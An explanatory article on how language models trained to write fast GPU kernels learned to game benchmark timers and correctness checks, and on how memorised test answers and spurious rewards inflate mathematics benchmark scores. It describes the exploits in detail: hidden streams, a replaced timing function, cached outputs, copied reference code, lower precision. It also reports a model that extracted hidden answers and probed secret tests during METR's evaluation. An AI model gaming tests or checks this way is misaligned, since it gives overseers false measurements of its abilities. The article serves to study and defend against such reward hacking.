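In Habitat, the recorded path could be shorter than the distance the agent had travelled. Benchmarks for GPU code have had a similar fault, recording much shorter running times for some programs than they really took. Language models trained to write fast code learned to produce such programs.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. A kernel is a small program that runs on it, for example to multiply two tables of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their time on operations like this, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and run. Programmers usually write kernels for NVIDIA's chips in CUDA, the company's programming platform, and few can do it well.

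### How a model learns to write faster kernels

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a reference program written in PyTorch, a neural network library, and the model has to write a faster program that produces the same output. The tasks cover 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks.

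The language model is the agent, and the program it writes is its action. The reward comes from two checks:

1. Run both programs on random inputs and compare the outputs. The standard test uses five inputs, but Li and colleagues used 1,000.
2. If the outputs match, time both programs and calculate the speed-up, r = (reference time) / (new program's time).

The model writes several programs for the same task. Training gives each program the value (r − mean) / (standard deviation), where r is the program's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes programs with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

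Li and colleagues also included two earlier programs and their speed-ups in each prompt and asked the model to work out why one was faster before writing its own. The selection favours high-scoring programs, so an exploit that training reinforces can also appear in later prompts as an example to learn from.

A very large speed-up can be legitimate. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference program builds the whole diagonal matrix and does a full multiplication, mostly by zeros. The trained model's program multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which made it 64 times faster. This is a real improvement, although much of it comes from how wasteful the reference program was.

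### Work the timer didn't see

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and work in different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench's timer measured only the main stream. Some of the generated programs created extra streams and did their calculations there, so the timer stopped before the calculations were finished. The output was still correct as long as they finished before the checker read it.

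Li and colleagues found two other exploits early in training. The model reduced the size of the problem, for example by processing fewer inputs in each batch. It also saved results and returned them when an input address repeated, which sometimes passed the correctness check.

Suppose the reference program takes 10 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 inputs, and that the time is proportional to the size of the batch:

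| Program | Time on the clock | Recorded speed-up | Real speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuinely better kernel | 8 ms | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Same work moved to a second stream, with 0.5 ms left on the main one | 0.5 ms | 20 | 0.95 |
| Same kernel with the batch cut from 64 to 16 | 2.5 ms | 4 | 1 |

The second program really takes 10.5 milliseconds, slightly longer than the reference. But its reward is 16 times that of the genuinely better kernel, so training will strongly favour it.

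*CUDA-L1*, a web page by DeepReinforce, the company behind the system, reports that 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) used the stream exploit in the initial implementation. The overall speed-up was 18-fold, and the page calls these gains "entirely fake".

Li and colleagues timed each program on its own GPU, running it and the reference in random order for 30 minutes. They split the results into seven groups and took the median of the group averages. If the speed-up was above 3, they repeated the measurement on another GPU of the same type and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. These are good precautions against random errors, but the stream exploit causes the same error every time, so a second GPU with the same timer would give the same false result.

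The researchers write that such exploits often take careful human inspection to detect, and that nobody can anticipate them before training. The second claim seems too strong, because anyone who knows that GPUs have several streams could ask what happens if a program uses one that the timer doesn't measure. But thinking of every such question in advance is much harder.

DeepReinforce fixed the stream exploit by making the timer wait for all streams to finish. It also changed the prompt to prohibit shrinking the problem sizes and reusing saved results. Instructions are a weaker defence because the model is still rewarded for breaking them. DeepReinforce says prompting alone wasn't enough to stop the stream exploit.

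### The corrected speed-up

The paper's abstract gives a mean speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42 on the A100, the GPU used in training. At least one version of the paper has this abstract but still lists a mean of 17.7 in its results tables, apparently from before the timing fix. The same version gives two sets of figures for four other GPUs:

| GPU | Mean in results tables | Mean in abstract | Median in results tables | Median in abstract |
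|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 17.7 | 3.12 | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| L40 | 16.5 | 3.12 | 1.65 | 1.31 |
| RTX 3090 | 19.0 | 2.50 | 1.44 | 1.18 |
| H100 | 17.8 | 2.39 | 1.71 | 1.32 |
| H20 | 13.9 | 2.37 | 1.54 | 1.34 |

On the A100, the mean speed-up fell by 82% but the median by only 22%. The timer alone may not explain these drops, since the researchers may also have retrained the model or generated new programs. But extreme values can pull up a mean, as they did in Q\*bert. For example, if 168 programs have a speed-up of 1.5 and the other 82 have a false speed-up of 50, the mean is 17.4 and the median is 1.5.

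The programs were timed in the same faulty way on all five GPUs, so the false gains appeared on each one. The high means could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the gains were real.

Other conclusions in that version may also be unreliable. In the results tables, the new training method has a mean speed-up of 17.7, compared with 11.4 for a standard method. If both figures predate the fix, the new method may just have been better at finding the exploit. That version also cites a mean speed-up of 50.8 on complete networks as a sign of strong potential for speeding up real language models.

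Even the corrected mean of 3.12 includes at least one program with a speed-up of 120, which alone contributes 0.48 to the average. The median of 1.42 is a better guide to the speed-up on a typical task. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that CUDA-L1 was trained and tested on the same 250 tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on new ones. This problem is separate from the timer and closer to that of memorised benchmark answers.

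### Passing with the reference program's answer

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model on 180 KernelBench tasks, found that a kernel could also pass the correctness check when it computed only part of the output correctly. The benchmark ran the reference program first, and the kernel then reused the memory that held the reference's output, so the rest of the answer was already there.

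If a kernel calculates only half of the output in half the time, but the output still passes the checker as complete and correct, the timer records a speed-up of 2. In the extreme case, the kernel does nothing at all. *KernelBench v0.1*, a post by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists do-nothing kernels among the known exploits.

Testing on more random inputs wouldn't expose the fault, because the reference program calculates the correct answer for each one and the kernel can reuse it. Baronio and colleagues fixed the fault by running the tested kernel first, when there is no reference answer in memory. They describe the fault as a bug in the benchmark and don't say how many of their model's kernels benefited from it.

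They did see their models cheat in simpler ways, especially the smaller ones. Some programs copied the PyTorch reference. Others contained a broken kernel and a fallback that called PyTorch when the kernel failed. The reward for a correct program was

S = 0.3 + (reference time) / (kernel time)

and an incorrect program got 0. A copy of the reference therefore earned about 1.3 without any improvement in speed.

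This can be enough to teach a weak model to cheat. Suppose the model writes 16 programs for a task; 15 fail and one is a copy. The group's mean reward is 0.08 and its standard deviation is 0.31, so the copy's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. A single successful program that scored 20 would also be 3.9 standard deviations above its group's mean, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. When a model can't yet write working kernels, a worthless copy is therefore reinforced as strongly as an excellent program would be.

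Baronio and colleagues responded by switching to a more capable model and giving zero reward to any program that contained certain PyTorch functions or the commands used for fallbacks. These rules are crude, since a legitimate program could use the same commands, but they are hard to get around by accident.

The stronger model still avoided the difficult part. In tasks that combined several operations, it rewrote the easy ones and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The resulting program worked and might even have been faster than the reference. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the exercise. An engineer who only wants fast code might be happy with it, but the researchers wanted a model that could write the whole program in CUDA.

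With these checks in place, the final model's results were modest. On 100 tasks it had not trained on, its best attempt at each averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, up from 0.53 before this training.

### A catalogue of exploits

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a newer benchmark from NVIDIA with 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. They ran a group of AI agents on it to find fast programs, and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for exploits. The most common were:

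| Exploit | How it works | Main defence | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade | Calculates with less precise numbers, then converts the result back | Smaller permitted error | 259 (6.4%) |
| Monkey patching | Replaces the benchmark's timing function with one that reports a shorter time | Check that the function is still at its original memory address | 134 (3.3%) |
| Stream injection | Moves work to a stream the timer doesn't watch | Ban extra streams | 100 (2.5%) |
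| Cached output | Saves the answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing | Copy the inputs to a new address before each run | 67 (1.6%) |

The rarer exploits include hiding work in background threads and skipping the calculation after the first correctness check. In another, called lazy evaluation, the program returns a placeholder and does the calculation only when the checker compares the output with the right answer, after the timer has stopped. The benchmark blocks this by accepting only ordinary, fully calculated outputs.

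These figures cover what agents try while searching for fast programs, not what reinforcement learning on this benchmark would teach a model, so the 14.5% isn't comparable with the 32.8% for CUDA-L1. They also include only the exploits that the researchers detected.

Some rejected submissions are less clearly dishonest than others. Replacing the timing function is hard to defend, but programmers often use less precise numbers to save time, and many neural networks tolerate this well. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision when the result stays within a tight error limit. Precision downgrades make up 44% of the rejected submissions, so the share of blatant cheating is probably well below 14.5%.

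The ban on extra streams blocks exploits, but it also rules out a legitimate way to speed up some programs. Lin and colleagues accept this because they expect large language-model kernels to gain little from extra streams.

Catching exploits that the automatic checks miss still requires reading the code. A language model reviews every submission, and people review any program that might become a new baseline. But some submissions contained machine code disguised as ordinary text, which a reviewer can't easily read. Others had flaws that could have been honest mistakes. One program recorded GPU operations for later replay, but the recording missed the kernel. The kernel ran once during the recording, which filled in the correct answer, and the timed replays did nothing.

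### When a speed-up is too good to be true

Lin and colleagues also compare each program with the fastest time the hardware allows. A program has to do a certain number of calculations and move a certain amount of data, and the chip can do each only so fast. The minimum time is therefore

T_min = max(calculations / calculations per second, bytes / bytes per second)

For one of Lin and colleagues' tasks, the calculations need at least 0.06 milliseconds. Moving the data, about 126 megabytes, would take only 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's 8 terabytes per second, so the calculations set the limit. A reading of 0.02 milliseconds would probably mean the measurement is wrong, however slow the reference program was. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the limit as a reason to inspect the program.

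This is a better warning sign than a large speed-up, which may only mean that the reference was slow. In their data, a program's speed-up over PyTorch was almost unrelated to how close it came to the hardware limit (a correlation of 0.10). Some programs were ten times faster than PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the limit.

But the check catches only extreme cases. If a legitimate program takes 0.30 milliseconds and an exploit cuts the recorded time to 0.10, the time is still above the limit and looks like an excellent result. The limit can also be wrong, because the calculation uses the size of the data but not its contents, so it may miss legitimate savings like the one for the diagonal matrix.

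Another option is to limit the reward for an extreme speed-up. Dai and colleagues gave a program −1 if it was incorrect, 1 if it was correct, 2 if it was also more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it was more than 5% faster than PyTorch's automatic optimiser too. They did this mainly because raw speed-ups favour easy tasks and produce outliers, but it also means a false 20-fold speed-up gets no more reward than a real 1.2-fold one that clears both thresholds. A cheating program can still get the top reward, so they also protected the test scripts from changes and made the timer wait for the GPU to finish.

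### How to count the runs that cheated

After finding the exploits, researchers still have to decide how to treat the affected results. In the earlier example with 82 false speed-ups, counting them at face value gives a mean speed-up of 17.4, discarding them gives 1.5, and scoring them as zero, like incorrect programs, gives 1.0.

The same choice greatly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026), which tests AI models, estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in the time it takes a person) that it can complete half the time. The estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

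METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the secret tests.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
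|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which seems the most sensible of the three methods for measuring what the model achieved within the rules. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have done so, and the result is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

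Discarding the affected runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral compromise. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI, and on the general trend in AI, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Researchers could correct the clock and time the same kernels again. But if the model looked up the answer during a run, there is no honest attempt to rescore, so METR would have to close the loophole and run the task again.

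## Mathematics training for language models: recalled benchmark answers

Unlike the GPU benchmarks, which recorded false running times, mathematics tests for language models usually score answers correctly. But when a model gives the right answer, it is unclear whether it worked the answer out or had seen it before.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. A round of training has three steps:

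1. The model writes several solutions to each problem, often 16.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and gives a reward r of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if not.
3. As in CUDA-L1, training scales each reward against the others for the same problem. The result is called the advantage, A, and its sign determines whether the words in that solution become more or less likely.

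In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), if 4 of 16 solutions to a problem are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, the problem has no effect.

Researchers often test the trained model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in the model's pre-training data, the web text it learns from before any reinforcement learning.

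### Rewards that should not have worked

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with rewards that had less and less to do with correctness. The training problems came from a separate collection. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and these were its gains after 300 steps:

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
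|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| One example | Matching the known answer, with a single problem used throughout | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | Matching a wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

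The gain from random rewards is the most surprising, because a coin flip contains no information about mathematics. The gain is far too large to be sampling error, which is about 2 points on 500 questions. The researchers then changed the probability of a reward from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, a batch of 64 problems with 16 solutions each contains about one rewarded solution. The model stayed unchanged only when the probability was zero, because training then had no rewards to act on.

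For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues labelled the training problems by majority vote and kept those where the majority was wrong. They suggest that many of these wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reward still favours mostly sound reasoning.

Other models reacted very differently:

| Model | Accuracy before training | Rewards that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | All six |
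| Qwen2.5-7B (general-purpose) | 41.6% | Most, including wrong answers |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | Only the more informative ones |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | Only correct answers |

Accuracy on a public test did not reveal the problem. A 21-point gain on MATH-500 would normally count as a success for a new training method, and many researchers were testing new methods mainly on Qwen models. The first sign of trouble was that accuracy rose in a control experiment using a reward that should not have worked. When Shao and colleagues tried two recently published methods on other model families, the gains often disappeared.

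The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including spurious rewards as routine controls. In the 2025 abstract, Shao and colleagues suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning learned earlier, but in the revised abstract they state that gains from random rewards can arise without any real improvement in capability.

### A misleadingly low starting score

Some of the gain comes from how the researchers prompted the untrained model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without its official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's question. The model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards had brought Shao and colleagues' model to about 70.8%, roughly the score the untrained model reached without the template.

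Shao and colleagues report on their web page *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt, made of filler text for testing page layouts, raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

The chat version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had already been trained on conversations in the template. It scored 82.2% with the template and 83.6% without it, and Wu and colleagues found that RLVR with the same rewards improved it only marginally. This suggests that random rewards help mainly when the prompt has made the starting score artificially low.

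Training with correct rewards did somewhat better, reaching 78.5%, about 6 points above the untrained model's best score. But the two teams used different test code, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence. None of this explains how the untrained model could score 72.2%.

### Finishing test questions from memory

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model had been trained on the benchmark questions by giving it only the beginning of each one and letting it continue. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, then solved it correctly, giving 7. Llama3.1-8B produced a different question, about divisors.

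Nobody could deduce 2²⁴ from those opening words, so this form of input ablation works much like a blind baseline.

The table shows how often the models, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest exactly, and how often Qwen's continuation contained the right answer. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the answer | Llama3.1-8B completes the question |
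|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The completion rates are better evidence of recall than correct answers are. A model can get an answer right by luck, and LiveMathBench is so hard that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only 7% of its questions even when it sees them in full. Reproducing a question's exact wording doesn't require mathematical skill.

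The two AIME tests are particularly useful to compare because they come from the same competition a year apart. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest for 17 of the 30 questions from 2024 and 5 of the 30 from 2025. Llama3.1-8B completed 4 and 3, which roughly indicates how many endings are easy to guess. On AIME 2024, Qwen also answered four questions correctly when given 40% of the text, the same number as when given the full questions.

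The comparison with Llama is less useful. Llama3.1-8B correctly answered 2.4% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, but only 1.6% of the full ones, so its score had little room to fall when the questions were shortened. Its chat version solved 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the shortened ones. Models may therefore be able to answer some shortened questions without memorisation, unless Llama had also seen some of the test.

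These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500. They don't establish that recall caused the gains from random rewards, because they come from the model before it was trained with those rewards. With the chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, down from 53.6% without it. The template evidently interfered with recall. Training that overcame the template's effects could have restored recall, which makes it more plausible that recall caused the gains.

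### Training on fresh arithmetic

Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on problems that the model couldn't have memorised. Their program generates arithmetic expressions that add, subtract, multiply and divide the whole numbers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 problems and tested on another 300, with separate experiments for problems of 5 and 10 steps.

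The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost always be zero. They used a graded reward instead:

r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns 0.80 and an answer of 210 earns 0.48.

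With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually exceeded the highest reward among 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced small, unreliable gains on 5-step problems, which faded on 10-step problems. Rewarding a common wrong answer was similarly ineffective. An inverted reward, which gave 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one, quickly destroyed the model's performance.

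Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500, and that the results rule out the alternative explanation, that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from a noisy reward. The experiment is too different from the original to support such a firm conclusion, because it changed the type of problem and the reward formula as well as the model's familiarity with the questions. Long arithmetic may also give a model less opportunity to benefit from choosing a better method, which is how the alternative explanation accounts for the gains on MATH-500.

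Shao and colleagues report some results that allow a fairer comparison, between old problems and new ones of the same type. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits contamination well, but each test has only 30 questions, so a single question is worth 3.3 points.

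### Bringing out an existing habit

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to how Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves problems. Before training, 65.0% of its MATH-500 solutions contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it also wrote out a predicted output. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions in ordinary language. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0%, but 28.0% is the figure that matches the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions containing Python to 95.6%.

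That shift alone accounts for less than half of the gain. If each kind of solution had kept its original accuracy, raising the share of solutions with Python from 65.0% to 95.6% would have increased overall accuracy to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points rather than the actual 21. The calculation is rough, because the questions that switched to Python may have been easier or harder than average.

The researchers also tested the habit of using Python directly, by making models begin every solution with a sentence saying they would use it. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but reduced Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding solutions merely for including the word "python" produced a similar or larger gain in the Qwen mathematics models. These interventions explain why strengthening the habit would help one model and harm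 another.

Shao and colleagues also combined their rewards with a ban on Python, so that any solution containing it got zero. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected. But the wrong-answer reward raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before, although it helped less on harder tests. Training must therefore also be able to raise the score without encouraging Python, and they mention less repetition as one possibility.

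### How noise can favour likely words

Both teams still had to explain how a random reward could push the model in a consistent direction. The advantages computed from random rewards average zero, so the updates should cancel out.

Both point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far the model can move from the version that wrote the solutions. Let ρ be the new probability of a word divided by its old probability. Leaving out averages over words and solutions, training maximises

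min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where "clip" replaces any value of ρ outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. The effect depends on how far the probability has already moved:

- If ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages both count, and random ones cancel out on average.
- If ρ is above 1.2, positive advantages no longer have any effect. Only the negative ones remain, and they push the probability down.
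- If ρ is below 0.8, only positive advantages have an effect, and they push the probability up.

A word with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down. But if it drifts below 0.68, clipping pushes it back up. A word with an old probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and it can easily cross either. Random drift therefore tends to favour words that were already likely.

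When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement. This supports the explanation that clipping caused the improvement, but not conclusively. Two of their three methods avoided clipping by making one update per batch instead of eight, so the model also trained less. With the third method, which removed clipping from the code, some runs still reached high accuracy, apparently by chance.

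*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies clipping under random rewards and argues that clipped updates mainly change the model's entropy, meaning how widely its probability is spread across possible next words. The researchers believe their training data is uncontaminated because it doesn't appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That is reasonable evidence about the training problems, but the model could still have been trained on the test questions.

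### What each explanation accounts for

Clipping doesn't decide between habit and recall, because it would strengthen either one. For Shao and colleagues, the likely words are the start of a Python solution. For Wu and colleagues, they are the numbers in a memorised answer. The evidence divides as follows:

| Observation | Existing habits | Recalled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo gain little from random rewards | Explained: they have no useful Python habit | Explained: Llama, at least, shows little sign of having memorised the test |
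| Qwen completes shortened test questions | Not explained | Explained |
| Gains are much smaller on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 | Not explained without a further assumption | Explained |
| Forcing Python helps only some models | Explained | Not explained |
| Qwen still gets the right answer when the numbers in a familiar question change | Explained | Not explained |
| Random rewards don't reliably help with fresh arithmetic | Explained if the habit is no use there | Explained |

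Both explanations probably contribute. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stops using Python when they retell a familiar problem as a different story, and they suspect that its pre-training data included many solutions with code. A model could learn both the answers and the habit of writing code from the same web pages.

A useful test would be to sort the MATH-500 questions by whether the untrained model can complete them and compare the gains from random rewards in the two groups. If recall is the main cause of the gains, accuracy should improve much less on the questions the model can't complete.

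### Looking inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the network. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained on misleading rewards, and began by measuring perplexity. For an answer of T words or word fragments, this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ))

where P(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct word at position t. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

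During training with wrong-answer rewards, Qwen's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers, meaning that it became more confident of the correct answers while getting worse at predicting the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high. This pattern would be expected if Qwen relied increasingly on stored answers, and it is hard to attribute to a general improvement in reasoning.

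The researchers then tried to locate the change within the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each word. The researchers ran the original model with the activity in one layer replaced by activity from the trained model, then checked whether the original model now got the answer right.

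Replacing MLP activity restored much more accuracy than replacing attention activity. The effect was strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21, whereas Llama showed no such pattern. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that the later layers adapt to it. Choosing those three layers seems somewhat arbitrary, since replacing activity in earlier layers also worked well.

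In their last intervention, they strengthened or weakened the signals of particular MLP neurons in these layers. They report that this can raise or lower performance on contaminated tests while leaving general reasoning intact. If so, these neurons affect the gains.

It is less clear that the neurons retrieve memorized answers. Yan and colleagues classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the model could also have improved because it started using Python or handled the template better. They suggest that better formatting may explain the small gains on LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards. Better formatting presumably helped on some MATH-500 questions too, and their method would count those as leaked.

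They also treat Minerva Math as contaminated because scores on it changed so much during training. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of the benchmark's 272 questions when given the first 60% of each.

### Training on the test itself

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025, revised 2026) raises a broader doubt about these benchmarks. Many come in two parts, a training split for practice and a test split for the final score. The paper's gap measure compares two models that start out identical:

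gap = (test score after training on the test split) − (test score after training on the training split)

Training on the test split is deliberate cheating, and it shows roughly how high a score the method can reach. In the paper, training on the training split gives nearly as high a score.

A small gap could mean that practice on the training split teaches everything the test requires. It could also mean that the model already knew many of the test answers, so seeing them again added little. The size of the gap isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It also doesn't show how well the model would do on other kinds of problems, because the two splits usually come from the same source, like the training and held-out levels in CoinRun.

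### Newer models

The next generation, Qwen3, shows the same signs of contamination. Wu and colleagues gave several versions the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and recorded how often they completed it exactly:

| Size (billions of weights) | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 32.0% | 5.8% |
| 14 | 43.6% | 7.4% |

Every version scored zero on LiveMathBench. The larger base models completed more of the MATH-500 questions, which fits the idea that larger models memorise more. The low rates for the chat versions are hard to interpret because these models are trained to reply to a question rather than continue its text, so they may still have memorised the answers. Yan and colleagues also found signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B.

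Neither team tested a model later than Qwen3, so their results don't show how much of these benchmarks more recent models have memorised. Repeating the work on later models would require newer questions, because LiveMathBench's May 2025 problems are now public and may be in those models' training data.
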